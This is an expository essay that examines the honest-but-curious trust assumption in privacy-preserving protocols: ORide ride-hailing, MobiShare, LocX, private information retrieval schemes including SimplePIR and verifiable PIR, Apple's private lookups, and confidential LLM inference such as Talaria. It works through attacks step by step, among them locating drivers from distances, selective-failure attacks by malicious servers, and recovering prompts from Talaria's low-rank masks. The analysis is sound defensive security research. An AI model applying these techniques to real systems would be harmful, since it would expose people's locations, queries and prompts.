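The proof also reduces privacy somewhat. It identifies the certificate of the driver who signed it, so the company can tell that the person now asking for a ride is one of that driver's past passengers. Pham and colleagues suggest adding anonymous payment and reputation systems. Without them, a service that adopts the proof to restrain cheating gives the company more information, even if the company is only curious and would not have cheated.

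The company may also be able to get around the proof, because nothing in Pham and colleagues' description ties it to the rider's temporary key. When a real request comes in, the company could apparently forward the rider's proof to the drivers with its own public key. It could then decrypt the drivers' coordinates, encrypt them again with the rider's key and continue as usual. The drivers would see a valid proof and the rider would get the right distances. If this works, the deterrence factor for this deviation is close to zero, and the risk to its reputation would not deter the company.

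Pham and colleagues also expect restraint because the company has little to gain. Drivers constantly come and go, and a stream of fake requests would slow down the company's own service. This reasoning is fair for tracking everybody all the time, but it applies much less to a company that wants to follow one person for one evening.

### The record of ride-hailing companies

In the introduction to the ORide paper, Pham and colleagues cite news reports about Uber to show how a company, or anyone with access to its records, can misuse them. Their examples include watching riders in real time for entertainment, tracking former lovers, looking up celebrities' trips and taking revenge on critical journalists. They also cite a report that drivers were tracked to find out whether they had attended protests.

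These examples are consistent with the honest-but-curious assumption. The people involved looked at data that the company had received in the ordinary way, and ORide is designed to make such data useless to them. None of the examples involves a malicious app or a tampered protocol.

They do count against the idea that a ride-hailing company will behave well because it fears for its reputation, since that fear evidently did not stop people from misusing the data. Someone willing to misuse data by searching a database might also be willing to send a few fake ride requests.

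### Failures without any deviation

A protocol may reveal too much even if everyone follows it. In ORide, the rider receives the distance to every free driver in the zone, including those not chosen. Kumaraswamy and colleagues showed that a curious rider can often use these distances to work out where the drivers are.

Their attack relies on ORide's coordinates being whole numbers. If the squared distance between rider and driver is 25, the driver must be at one of the twelve points with whole-number coordinates on a circle of radius 5 around the rider. Relative to the rider, these points are (±3, ±4), (±4, ±3), (±5, 0) and (0, ±5). The driver is also almost certainly on a road. In an example from Dallas, only four of the twelve points were on roads.

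Kumaraswamy and colleagues tested the attack on maps of New York, Dallas, Los Angeles and London, with zones of 1 to 900 square kilometers. The attack produced an average of about 20 candidate points per driver, and about 2 remained after they removed those outside the zone or off the road. In about 45% of cases only one point was left, so the rider knew exactly where the driver was. In a zone with 400 drivers, a single request would reveal the locations of about 180, taking two seconds per driver on a laptop. These results are for coordinates in whole meters. The settings that Pham and colleagues tested would divide Manhattan into squares of about 10 meters, and the share of drivers located might differ.

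Pham and colleagues expected outsiders to try to locate drivers by making several requests from different places and canceling them. ORide therefore requires a deposit with each request and shuffles the drivers' order every time, so that riders cannot tell which distances belong to the same driver. Neither measure protects drivers from a rider who makes one ordinary request.

As a remedy, Kumaraswamy and colleagues propose that each driver's phone encrypt a random point near the driver instead of the true position. The rider was left with about 15 candidates when the points were up to 50 meters away in Los Angeles, or up to 150 meters away in Dallas.

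Murthy and Vivek then found that riders who pool their results can locate drivers without maps, even when the distances are shuffled. Suppose three riders are at (2, 3), (5, 3) and (2, 7), and the drivers are at (5, 7) and (3, 3) as before. The first rider receives the squared distances 1 and 25, the second 4 and 16, and the third 9 and 17. Only three points fit one distance from each list: the two real positions and a false one at (1, 3). A fourth rider at (6, 5) receives 5 and 13, which rules out the false one. In their experiments, four riders located every driver. When the design used random points, twelve riders located between 25% and 50% of the drivers, to within twice the maximum displacement.

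The riders in both attacks follow the protocol exactly, so the company has no misconduct to detect. The encryption also works as intended. The attacks locate drivers using the distances that riders are supposed to receive, so a proof by simulation would not have revealed the problem.

Neither attack helps the company, which still sees only encrypted distances. Xie and colleagues later proposed a design and claimed that an honest-but-curious company could learn nothing about anyone's location from it. But Vivek (2025) shows in *Cryptanalysis of a Privacy-Preserving Ride-Hailing Service from NSS 2022* that the company can recover the location of the rider and of every driver who responds.

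Xie and colleagues describe each location with a list of numbers and split each number into small blocks, typically of one, two or four bits. To find the nearest driver, the company subtracts each of the rider's blocks from the matching block of each driver and sees the differences unencrypted. A two-bit block has a value from 0 to 3. If the rider's block is 2, drivers with blocks 0, 1, 2 and 3 produce the differences −2, −1, 0 and 1. Only a rider's block of 2 can produce all four of these differences, so the company learns the rider's block and can add it to each difference to get the drivers' blocks.

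The company only has to wait until every possible value has appeared among the drivers who respond. This takes about 3 drivers on average for one-bit blocks, 9 for two-bit blocks and 55 for four-bit blocks, which is not many in a busy city. Vivek had published a similar attack on an earlier design, and Xie and colleagues had tried to prevent it by matching people only within the same zone and time slot. Stronger encryption would not help either, because the attack uses only the unencrypted differences.

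Failures like these are common in this field. *A Survey on Privacy-Preserving Computing in the Automotive Domain* (Yuca, Matyunin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 62 designs for vehicles and related services, and describes attacks on several other ride-matching systems by users who break no rules. In one system, a curious rider could find at least 80% of the drivers who responded to a request. In another, any rider or driver could extract other users' secret keys. Some designers had proved their whole system secure, and others had argued only that its components were secure.

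Yuca and colleagues note that most of the designs assume semi-honest parties, although real attackers are often malicious. The attacks suggest that some of these designs don't protect people even from the weak adversary they assume, which is a more basic problem. A company could follow such a protocol exactly and still learn where its customers are.

### Two servers, or secrets among friends

*MobiShare*, by Wei, Xu and Li, divides users' information between two organizations instead of relying on a single company to run a cryptographic protocol correctly. A social network holds users' identities, and a separate location server holds their positions under false names. When a user reports a position, the cell tower replaces the user's identity with a false name and adds several dummy reports (four in the paper's tests). It then sends the positions to the location server and sends the social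 network a list of which false names belong to the user.

Neither server can link a name to a position, but together they could by matching the false names. Wei and colleagues therefore assume that no adversary controls both. They argue that data breaches usually involve a single system or a dishonest insider, and that independent organizations are unlikely to fall to the same attacker. They suggest that the location server could be run by a company for profit or by a privacy group such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Their argument is reasonable for hackers and insiders, but a court could order both organizations to hand over their records.

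MobiShare treats the cell towers as trusted and gives them access to everything. Wei and colleagues point out that American phone companies already know their customers' names and must be able to locate their phones to within 50 to 300 meters for emergency calls. So the design leaves people's movements visible to their phone company and only avoids giving another company the same knowledge.

MobiShare also includes a small test for cheating. When a user asks which strangers are nearby, the tower picks one of the results at random and checks that the person is close enough and has agreed to be visible at that distance. If not, the tower discards the whole reply and treats the location server as suspect. If one result in ten is improper, this check would miss it nine times out of ten.

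Puttaswamy, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Location Privacy in Geosocial Applications*, present a system called LocX, which hides locations with secrets that users share with their friends. It is meant for things like restaurant reviews that only friends can see. Each user chooses a secret angle θ and a secret shift *b*, and the user's phone changes every position (*x*, *y*) before sending it:

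(*x*, *y*) → (*x* cos θ − *y* sin θ + *b*, *x* sin θ + *y* cos θ + *b*)

This transformation rotates and shifts the map, so the distances between points stay the same. With an angle of 90 degrees and a shift of 10 in each coordinate, the rider's position from the earlier example, (2, 3), becomes (7, 12), and the drivers' positions, (5, 7) and (3, 3), become (3, 15) and (7, 13). The squared distances are still 25 and 1. The server can therefore find nearby points without knowing which part of the world they are in. Friends know the angle and the shift, so they can transform their own position and ask the server what the user has stored there.

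Puttaswamy and colleagues assume that the attacker, who may be an employee, a hacker or a government with a subpoena, can read everything on the servers and watch who fetches what. They also assume that the attacker only wants to learn locations and does not tamper with the data. In practice this is an honest-but-curious server, but they do not appeal to the server's reputation. Their attacker has gained access in order to read the data and has little reason to change anything.

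The server in LocX must not be able to tell which requests come from the same user. When a user looks up one place in the data of several friends, the server receives a different version of that place for each friend, and each version gives it two equations. The unknowns are the two coordinates of the place, plus a secret angle and shift for each friend. With one place and *n* friends, there are 2*n* equations and 2*n* + 2 unknowns, so there are too few equations to solve. But if the server can link requests about two places and two friends, it has eight equations and eight unknowns, and may be able to find both the places and the secrets.

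LocX therefore sends these requests through intermediaries, such as a user's office computer or an anonymity network. Some intermediaries might collude with the server, so users also add decoy points. If a user adds too few, the server can locate them for as long as the collusion lasts.

LocX also relies on friends not to pass the secrets to the server. A friend who does exposes the data of everyone who shared secrets with them. Puttaswamy and colleagues suggest changing the secrets from time to time and giving the new ones only to friends the user still trusts.

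## Private retrieval: looking up a record without revealing which one

The designers of LocX had to hide both which stored points a user fetched and what those points contained. Private information retrieval (PIR) deals with the first problem by letting a user fetch a record from a database without the server learning which one. The records themselves need not be secret. In *Private Information Retrieval*, Chor, Goldreich and colleagues give the example of an investor who looks up the price of one stock and doesn't want the database's operator to know which stock it is.

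An investor could hide which price they want by downloading all of them. Chor and colleagues prove that with a single server, essentially no method that sends less data gives perfect privacy, meaning privacy that no amount of computing power can break. Designers can avoid the full download by splitting the query between several servers or by encrypting it. Encryption protects the query only against a server with realistic computing power.

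### Two servers with the same database

The simplest scheme from Chor and colleagues uses two servers with identical copies of the database. Suppose the database is the four bits (1, 0, 1, 1) and the user wants the third. The servers use XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of its input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise.

1. The user's device tosses a coin for each record to choose a random set, say {1, 4}, and sends it to the first server.
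2. The device adds record 3 to the set and sends {1, 3, 4} to the second server. (If the coin tosses had already put record 3 in the set, the device would remove it.)
3. Each server replies with the XOR of the records in its set. The first computes 1 XOR 1 = 0, and the second computes 1 XOR 1 XOR 1 = 1.
4. The device combines the answers: 0 XOR 1 = 1, which is the third record.

Records 1 and 4 are in both sets, so they cancel out and leave only record 3. Neither server can tell which record the user wanted, because each receives a random set. The second server's set differs from the first by one record, but it is still random because each of the 16 possible sets is equally likely, whichever record the user wants.

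This version saves no traffic, because describing a set drawn from a million records takes a million bits. Chor and colleagues also give a two-server scheme whose traffic grows with the cube root of the database's size, so a database a thousand times larger needs about ten times the traffic.

If the two servers compare {1, 4} with {1, 3, 4}, they can tell that the user wanted record 3. The scheme therefore needs a separate assumption that the servers do not collude. Chor and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a detected violation would damage a server's reputation as badly as "if a bank were caught in fraud", so collusion would be far too risky.

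The second of the five conditions, that outsiders can detect deviation, is a problem for that argument, because colluding servers still send correct answers and the user notices nothing. Chor and colleagues also note that the servers may have to communicate anyway to keep their copies up to date, so they have an innocent reason to be in contact. They advise anyone who has more to lose than the server does to avoid schemes that depend on this assumption. That is sensible advice, but the user may not know how much the servers stand to gain from colluding, and therefore how tempted they are to do it.

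### One server and an encrypted question

*One Server for the Price of Two* (Henzinger, Hong and colleagues, 2023) calls the security of multi-server schemes "brittle" because it depends on the servers not colluding rather than on a hard mathematical problem. These schemes are also cumbersome because independent organizations have to coordinate to run them. The paper presents a single-server alternative, SimplePIR, which builds on a 1997 design by Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky.

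SimplePIR arranges the records in a grid. The database (1, 0, 1, 1) becomes two rows, (1, 0) and (1, 1), and record 3 is in the second row and first column. The device writes the selection vector (1, 0), with a 1 for the column it wants and a 0 for the other. Multiplying the grid by this vector picks out the first column. The first row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the second gives 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1. The device keeps the second result, which is record 3.

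The device has to encrypt the selection vector, or the server could see which column the device is requesting. In a toy version with small numbers, all arithmetic is modulo 1,000, and the device writes a 1 as 100 so that small errors will not matter. Everyone uses the same public numbers, 317 and 542. The device picks a secret number, 7, and two small random errors, 2 and −1.

1. The device computes 317 × 7 + 2 + 100 = 2,321 and 542 × 7 − 1 + 0 = 3,793, and sends the remainders, 321 and 793.
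2. The server multiplies the grid by these numbers. The first row gives 321. The second gives 321 + 793 = 1,114, which leaves 114.
3. The device also needs the grid multiplied by the public numbers, which is 317 for the first row and 317 + 542 = 859 for the second. It subtracts 7 times these from the server's answers. This gives 321 − 2,219 = −1,898, which leaves 102, and 114 − 6,013 = −5,899, which leaves 101.
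4. Rounded to the nearest hundred, both results are 100, so both entries in the column are 1.

Henzinger and colleagues call the pair (317, 859) the hint. It depends on the database but not on the query, so the server computes it once for all users, and each device can download it in advance. Most of the work is therefore done before the query. A server could easily guess a single secret number, but the real scheme uses a list of 1,024. The scheme's security depends on the learning-with-errors assumption that nobody can efficiently distinguish numbers masked this way from random ones.

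For a 1 GB database, the hint is 121 MB and each query takes 242 KB of traffic. The server has to process every record for every query, since skipping one would reveal that the user didn't want it. SimplePIR does this at 10 GB per second on one processor core. The fastest earlier single-server scheme ran at 259 MB per second on short records, and the fastest two-server schemes reach about 11.5 GB per second. Avoiding the non-collusion assumption therefore now adds very little computing time.

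Henzinger and colleagues apply their work to certificate transparency. A browser that checks whether a site's certificate is in the public log reveals which site its user is visiting. With DoublePIR, a variant of SimplePIR that has a smaller hint, the browser can run this check privately using 16 MB of downloads a week and about 1.5 KB per connection. This makes it easier for ordinary users to run checks that deter certificate authorities from cheating, but the checks are useful only if the server returns correct answers.

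### What a malicious server can do

In both designs, the device fixes its query before the server does anything, so a malicious server receives the same message as an honest one. This protects users better than ORide does, where the company could pass off its own public key as a rider's. In the slides for their conference talk, *SimplePIR* (2023), Henzinger and colleagues promise that the server learns nothing about the query "even if the server is malicious", but they promise a correct record only "if the server is honest".

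A dishonest server can therefore return false records. In *Authenticated private information retrieval*, Colombo, Nikitin and colleagues explain that in the single-server schemes they know of, the server can choose exactly what the user receives. It replaces every record with the one it has chosen and then follows the protocol, so it doesn't need to know which record the user asked for. In the two-server example, the first server could answer 1 instead of 0, and the user would get 1 XOR 1 = 0 instead of 1.

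False records can do serious harm. Colombo and colleagues mention a key directory that hands out false public keys and a software library that delivers malware in place of an update.

PIR needs an honest server for privacy as well as for correct answers, because a false record can reveal what the user asked for. If wrong answers were the only risk, reputation could be a reasonable safeguard, because people who receive false records have a chance of noticing.

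### How a false record reveals the question

An obvious remedy for false records is to have the database's owner sign each one, so that a device can reject any record with an invalid signature. Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky already saw that this kind of check opens the way to what cryptographers call a selective-failure attack. Suppose a server runs a directory of public keys and suspects that Alice is about to look up Bob:

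1. The server spoils the signature on Bob's record and leaves all the others alone.
2. Alice's device sends its encrypted query, and the server processes it in the usual way.
3. If Alice asked for anyone else, the signature is valid and her device carries on. If she asked for Bob, her device rejects the record.
4. The server watches what happens next. The device may repeat the query, or Alice may complain that the directory isn't working.

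If Alice's device rejects the record, the server learns that she asked for Bob's record, and if the device accepts it, the server learns that she didn't. The server can do this without breaking the encryption because it has made the device's response depend on which record she requested.

In Paverd and colleagues' terms, the device's reaction adds one more bit to the messages the server receives. With an honest server this bit is always "accepted", so it carries no information. The promise of privacy against a malicious server therefore holds only if the server never finds out how the device reacted. Dietz and Tessaro, in *Fully Malicious Authenticated PIR*, consider such attacks realistic because applications usually behave differently after a failure.

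Even if the server's operator has no guess about which record the device wants, the operator can corrupt half the records at once and observe how the device reacts. Each reaction halves the number of possibilities, so if the device keeps requesting the same record, about 20 queries are enough to identify it among a million. A device that automatically retries after an error makes this easy.

The attack works without signatures. A server that translates website names into network addresses can replace one site's address with that of a machine it controls. Anyone who then connects to that machine must have looked up that site.

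Fear of exposure is unlikely to deter a server from attacking one person. The target notices nothing unless the server's guess is right, and then sees only a damaged record, which looks like an ordinary technical fault. If the server can tell which queries come from Alice, it can also give everyone else the intact database. The honest-but-curious assumption is therefore needed for privacy as well as for correct answers.

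*Publicly Verifiable Private Information Retrieval Protocols Based on Function Secret Sharing* (Zhu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) notes that most classic PIR schemes assume honest-but-curious servers. Its two-server schemes let any third party check an answer without learning the query. This should make an accusation of cheating easier to believe, because others can check the evidence, as they can with the certificates of cheating that Asharov and Orlandi designed.

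### What it costs to drop the assumption

Colombo and colleagues set out to build schemes in which any misbehavior by the server makes the device reject the answer, whichever record it wanted. The rejection then reveals nothing about the query. They call this authenticated PIR. (Others call it verifiable PIR, though some earlier schemes with that name do not prevent selective failure.)

With two servers, at least one of them honest, the protection barely slows a lookup. On a directory of 3.5 million public keys, a lookup took 1.11 seconds with it and 1.10 seconds without. Ke, Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Authenticated PIR*, prove that some multi-server schemes need no added mechanism for this protection. If a scheme almost never lets a coalition of servers pass off a wrong record, it also keeps a coalition of that size from learning anything through selective failure.

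The fastest protected single-server scheme that Colombo and colleagues built in 2023 needed 30 to 100 times as much computation as the best unprotected ones, and it worked on records of a single bit. It also required the user to get an honest digest, a short fingerprint of the database, from somewhere other than the server. The user can do this if an independent organization publishes the data and somebody else hosts it. But Dietz and Tessaro point out that a streaming service or a company that checks whether passwords have leaked makes its own digest.

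Dietz and Tessaro show how a server could exploit this. The records should all be 0 or 1, and the device rejects any other value. A malicious server can make a digest for the two-record database (2, 1). A device that asks for the first record gets 2 and rejects it, while a device that asks for the second gets 1 and accepts it, so the server can again tell the two queries apart.

Their remedy, published in 2024, has two parts. In a database of *N* records, the device treats any nonzero value from −*N* to *N* as a 1, so the 2 no longer causes a rejection. To rule out values beyond that range, the device first sends validation queries. In each, it requests the sum of a random selection of records, which should be between 0 and *N*. If one record is out of range, the sum with that record and the sum without it differ by more than *N*, so at most one of the two can pass. Each validation query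 therefore has at least a 1 in 2 chance of exposing the server. The server can't answer only the validation queries correctly, because they look the same as ordinary ones.

Running 80 validation queries would almost certainly expose a bad digest. For a 4 GB database, the queries take about 260 MB of traffic, and the device has to store only a 6 MB digest. The server still has to do a lot of computation.

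Dietz and Tessaro also suggest that one validation query per user may be enough if many users share the same digest and have a way to complain. About half of them would catch a cheating server, which they consider a strong incentive for honesty. This is the covert-adversary argument with a deterrence factor of 1/2 per user, and the chance that ten users would all miss the cheating is about one in a thousand. But the argument depends on everyone having the same digest, because a server that gave one journalist a different digest would have an even chance of cheating her undetected.

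### VeriSimplePIR and its successor

De Castro and Lee's VeriSimplePIR (2024) instead adds a check to SimplePIR. The device chooses some of the grid's rows at random and obtains their sum in advance, through an encrypted exchange that hides the selection from the server. In the toy example, suppose it chooses both rows, (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose sum is (2, 1). When the device later sends the query (321, 793), the server's two answers must add up to 2 × 321 + 1 × 793 = 1,435, which leaves 435 modulo 1,000. An honest server's answers, 321 and 114, add up to 435.

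Suppose the server changes record 3 from 1 to 0 to find out whether the user wants it. The second row becomes (0, 1), and its answer becomes 793. The two answers add up to 1,114, which leaves 114 instead of 435, so the device rejects them. The device would also reject them if the user wanted the other column. With the same secret and errors, its query would be (221, 893) and the answers should leave 335, but with the altered record they would again leave 114.

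An encrypted 0 is a large, random-looking number, so every record affects the answer, including those the user didn't request. A signature check covers only the requested record, so its result reveals which record that was.

A single selection can miss a change in a row it leaves out, so the device uses many selections at once. With 40 of them, the chance that all miss a given change is less than one in a trillion. The server must also prove that the numbers in its database are small, because multiplying by a large number would magnify the random errors until the rounding failed.

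VeriSimplePIR can prove only a loose limit on the size of these numbers, so it has to leave room for bigger errors. It therefore packs less data into each number and needs a larger grid. Zhang, Wang and colleagues removed this disadvantage in *Can Verifiable PIR Match the Online Efficiency of SimplePIR?* (2026). Their server applies an error-correcting code to the database, which spreads any change over many positions, and publishes hashes of the result. A device can then check a few random positions to confirm that the server is using the database it committed to. This method can prove a much tighter limit, so for an 8 GB database each number can hold 24 or 25 bits instead of VeriSimplePIR's 16.

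A protected query now needs the same traffic and server computation as a SimplePIR query. Zhang and colleagues measured 69 milliseconds per query for a 512 MB database and 1,244 for a 16 GB one, compared with 68 and 1,238 for SimplePIR. VeriSimplePIR took 1,811 milliseconds for 16 GB. Within three years, the overhead of a protected query fell from a factor of at least 30 to less than 2%.

Most of the remaining cost comes before the first query. The new scheme has two versions, one with an approximate proof of the numbers' size and one with an exact proof. The costs for each device that uses an 8 GB database are:

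| | SimplePIR | VeriSimplePIR | New scheme, approximate proof | New scheme, exact proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic per query | 836 KB | 1,024 KB | 836 KB | 836 KB |
| Traffic before the first query | 836 MB | 3,173 MB | 3,092 MB | 3,600 MB |
| Preparation time | not given | 241 s | 234 s | 239 s |
| Storage on the device | 836 MB | 1,044 MB | 852 MB | 852 MB |

The SimplePIR hint is larger here than in Henzinger and colleagues' tests, partly because Zhang and colleagues use 64-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. The server also has to make the digest once for each database. For a 512 MB database, this took 546 seconds with the approximate proof, 988 seconds with the exact one, and 733 seconds with VeriSimplePIR.

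These setup requirements limit where the scheme is useful. For a 1 GB database, preparation takes at least 1,093 MB of traffic. Downloading the entire database would use less traffic and be perfectly private, though the device would have to store 1 GB instead of about 300 MB. The scheme is more useful for large databases that users query often, and less suitable for those that change daily, because each change alters the hint and the digest. A 2026 scheme by Rathee, Lee and Popa needs much less storage on the device, but according to Zhang and colleagues its server costs are 2.5 times those of VeriSimplePIR.

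Verification shows that an answer comes from the database the server committed to, but even with better cryptography it cannot show that the database is accurate.

### Apple's private lookups

Apple devices use private information retrieval to fetch company logos for emails, identify callers and check whether a web address is on a list of adult sites. Outside companies can also identify callers through Apple's Live Caller ID Lookup feature. When a call comes in, the phone sends an encrypted query to the company's server, which returns the caller's name or a spam warning without the company learning the number.

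PIR normally fetches a record by its position, so looking one up by a keyword, such as a phone number, requires an extra step. *Wally* (Asi, Boemer and colleagues, 2024) describes one solution from Apple's researchers. The server uses two public formulas to turn each keyword into two possible positions and stores the record at one of them. The device privately fetches both.

According to Apple's *Understanding how Live Caller ID Lookup preserves privacy*, queries also pass through two relays, run by different parties, that hide the phone's network address. To prove it is entitled to use the service, the phone uses tokens that the company can't link to a user. The system doesn't share the numbers it looks up with the company's own app on the phone.

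*Announcing Swift Homomorphic Encryption* (Boemer, Tarbe and Rishi) explains what Apple's server can't learn but describes no way to check its answers, so users have to assume that the company returns the record it really holds. One reason may be the setup that verifiable PIR requires. Apple's version sends phones only a small amount of information about the database in advance, which, according to the Apple engineers, lets it handle very large databases with frequent updates.

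The missing check probably matters less here than in a key directory. To carry out a selective-failure attack, the company would have to see how a phone reacted and know whose phone it was, and the relays and tokens make both difficult. Verification also wouldn't stop the company from labeling a rival's number as spam, since the company decides what goes into the database. Concern for its reputation is more likely to prevent that, because the label appears on the screen and the rival can complain.

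Apple's Enhanced Visual Search uses the method from the *Wally* paper to recognize landmarks in a user's photos. The device turns part of a photo into a list of numbers that describes its content, encrypts the list, and asks the server to compare it with known landmarks. To reduce computation, the server searches only one group of similar landmarks, which the device identifies without encryption. The choice of group could reveal roughly what is in the photo, so devices also send fake queries, and a third party's relay hides where each query came from.

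Asi and colleagues assume that the server is semi-honest and does not collude with the relay service. They justify the second assumption on reputational and financial grounds, arguing that anonymization services have "strong disincentives" to collude with any one server because many applications depend on them. But as with the two servers of Chor and colleagues, users could not detect collusion, because they would still get the right landmarks.

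The protection is also statistical. In the version Apple runs, adding or removing one person's photo library can change the probability of anything the server might see by at most a factor of about 2.2, plus an allowance of one in a million. Asi and colleagues tested a stricter setting, with a factor of about 1.1.

Apple runs the server for its own databases and also writes the software that creates the encrypted query. That software can read the photo or web address, so outsiders would have to examine the software, as with the ORide app, to find out whether it sends the photo or address to Apple some other way.

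## AI inference: papers that assume an honest-but-curious provider

A private lookup retrieves one record from a server's database, whereas a chatbot has to run a long computation on whatever the user types. The provider normally receives that text in readable form, so the honest-but-curious assumption protects users only if the service also runs a protocol that hides the prompt. Apple has deployed one such system for private inference, and researchers have proposed many others.

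### The economic argument

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, by Huang, Zhao and colleagues, applies the reputation argument to AI. They write that the cloud provider is "economically motivated to follow the inference protocol faithfully", because its business depends on customers' trust, which detected tampering would destroy.

The argument is probably stronger for an AI provider than for a ride-hailing company. AI providers sell to banks and hospitals, which have secrets to protect and can take a large contract elsewhere. Huang and colleagues point out that JPMorgan, Citi and Goldman Sachs restricted their employees' use of ChatGPT, and that Italy temporarily banned it. This happened without anyone catching the provider tampering with a protocol, and proof of tampering would presumably lose it more business.

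Suppose tampering would earn a provider $1 million but lose it $1 billion in contracts if customers found out. Then the expected loss εL exceeds the gain G whenever the chance of discovery is above one in a thousand. The provider would also need engineers to write and run the altered software, and any of them might reveal the tampering.

The banks' restrictions also suggest that they did not consider the provider's reputation a sufficient safeguard. Huang and colleagues also justify the assumption by saying that attestation and software restrictions already limit what each side can do. These measures are a real constraint where they apply. They add that most earlier work on confidential inference makes the same assumption, but this is not evidence about how providers behave.

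### How Talaria masks a prompt

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each one as a list of numbers. Some steps multiply these numbers by the model's weights, which the provider wants to keep secret. Other steps, such as rescaling the numbers or choosing the next token, don't need the weights.

Huang and colleagues' system, Talaria, uses a confidential virtual machine, a trusted execution environment that contains a whole virtual computer, to run the steps that don't need the secret weights. The client checks this machine by remote attestation. The machine masks the numbers and sends them to the provider's ordinary graphics processors (GPUs), which do the multiplications.

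Suppose a token's numbers are E = (2, 1) and the weights W have the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). The model needs the product EW, which is (2 × 1 + 1 × 0, 2 × 2 + 1 × 1) = (2, 5). During setup, the virtual machine sends the GPU a public base, (1, 3). The GPU multiplies it by W and returns (1, 5). Then, for each token:

1. The virtual machine picks a private factor, say 4, and multiplies the base by it to get the mask (4, 12).
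2. It adds the mask to E and sends the GPU the result, (6, 13).
3. The GPU multiplies this by W and returns (6, 25).
4. The virtual machine subtracts 4 × (1, 5) = (4, 20) and is left with (2, 5).

The virtual machine gets the right product without having W, and the GPU never receives (2, 1). In the real system, each list has thousands of numbers and the base has many rows, each with its own private factor. The masking does not change the model's answers.

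Huang and colleagues tested Talaria against three published attacks that reconstruct text from a model's intermediate numbers. The strongest trains a classifier to recognize which token produced a given list of these numbers. It recovered an average of 97.56% of prompt tokens without protection and 1.34% with Talaria. For responses, the figure fell from 97.51% to 1.25%. An earlier design that protects only the prompt left about 97.5% of response tokens recoverable.

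The threat model excludes physical attacks, side channels (clues such as timing), compromised supply chains and denial of service. It also excludes a provider that sends malformed messages or bypasses the attested software. Excluding physical attacks is a major limitation because the virtual machine runs on hardware in the provider's building.

Attestation doesn't cover the GPU either, so a provider could load a cheaper model before setup. The masking would work just as well with the wrong weights, and the client would get a correctly unmasked answer from a model it hadn't requested.

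### What a curious provider could work out

The masking has a more basic problem, which exists even if the provider doesn't cheat. The provider has to know the base to multiply it by W, so it knows that every mask is a multiple of (1, 3) and that the second number in the mask is always three times the first. When it receives (6, 13), it can compute 3 × 6 − 13 = 5. The mask cancels out, so the provider learns that three times the first number in the hidden input, minus the second, is also 5 (3 × 2 − 1).

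This fact alone does not determine E, because (3, 4) would also give 5. But the provider owns the model and knows which numbers stand for which token. If the vocabulary consisted of (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 3), the provider would calculate 5, 2 and −3 for them and recognize E as (2, 1). In a real model, if each token has *d* numbers and the base has *m* rows, the provider can calculate *d* − *m* independent facts like this one. With 4,000 numbers and 1,000 rows, that is 3,000 facts per token. The input to a typical model's first multiplication depends only on the token, so the provider could probably identify most tokens by comparing these facts with its vocabulary.

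Huang and colleagues write in the paper's appendix that the masks must not lie in a "publicly known low-dimensional subspace", because the provider could then recover information about E exactly. They suggest drawing masks from a pseudorandom generator so that the masks cover the full space. But their protocol builds each mask by multiplying private factors by the public base, which has fewer rows than the list has numbers. In the example, the mask is still a multiple of (1, 3), however randomly the virtual machine picks its factor.

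This is hard to fix without revealing the weights to the virtual machine. If the virtual machine used an unrestricted mask such as (4, 7), it would need to subtract (4, 7)W = (4, 15), which it can't work out from (1, 5). Adding a second row, (0, 1), to the base would allow any mask, but the GPU would then also return (0, 1)W = (0, 1), the second row of W. Subtracting three times this row from (1, 5) gives (1, 2), the first row. The masks would then hide the prompt, but the virtual machine would have learned the weights. Huang and colleagues keep the base small to prevent this.

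They also recommend using different bases for different weight matrices, which appears to make the leak worse because a model typically multiplies the same input by three matrices in each attention layer. Suppose the virtual machine masks (2, 1) again, this time with the base (1, 1) and a private factor of 5, and sends (7, 6). The provider subtracts 6 from 7 and learns that the first hidden number is 1 more than the second. Combined with the first fact, this gives two equations with one solution, (2, 1).

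Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any provider can tell two inputs apart. If the mask's numbers are independent and spread evenly over a range λ, the provider guesses correctly with probability at most

1/2 + D/(2λ)

where D is the total difference between the inputs (as long as D is no larger than λ). For (2, 1) and (1, 1), D is 1, so a range of 1,000 limits the provider to 50.05%. But the mask's numbers in the example are not independent. The provider calculates 5 for one input and 2 for the other, so it is right every time, however large the private factor is. The appendix says that the limit would have to change for "structured or low-rank randomness", which is the kind that the protocol uses.

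Unless the actual software differs from this description, Talaria does not protect prompts from a provider that follows every step of the protocol. The 1.34% figure shows that three existing attacks failed, but as Huang and colleagues describe them, none of these attacks uses the public base to cancel the mask. Several ride-hailing designs failed in a similar way, because the server could find people's locations from the messages the protocol gave it.

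Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, found a similar weakness in systems with the opposite purpose, protecting a company's model from the owner of the device it runs on. To save time, these systems build their masks from a small, fixed set of precomputed ones. The set is secret, but an attacker can work out the space it spans from repeated observations. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model in about six minutes. A provider running Talaria wouldn't need to work out this space, because its base is public.

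### Three other threat models

In *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the client disguise the model as well as the prompt. The client shuffles the vocabulary in a secret order, so that the token for "Bob" might become the one for "river". It changes the model's weights to match, adds some noise, and uploads the disguised model to the server. The server runs it normally and returns shuffled tokens, which the client translates back.

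Inside the model, pairs of changes largely cancel out. In the earlier example, the disguised model could represent the token as (2, 3) instead of (2, 1) and replace W with a matrix whose rows are (1, 1) and (0, 1). The product would still be (2, 5).

Lin and colleagues assume that the server "faithfully provides the inference service", but they don't justify this assumption in their threat model. The server may have access to the model, know how the disguise works, train its own attack models and count how often each token appears. Counting is a natural attack because the shuffled vocabulary works like a substitution cipher, in which common words stay common. A server that keeps its logs for longer has more tokens to count. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the attacks recovered fewer than 5% of tokens, and a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost at most 3.5% of its accuracy. But the client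 needs the weights to disguise them, so the method doesn't suit a provider that keeps its model secret.

*PromptGraph* (Gu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) removes private details from the prompt without changing the model. Software on the user's device divides the text into phrases and gives each one a privacy score. It also estimates how much the phrases depend on one another, because hiding one may make the rest hard to understand. It replaces a phrase with a placeholder if the gain in privacy is greater than the loss of context, and restores the original when the answer arrives.

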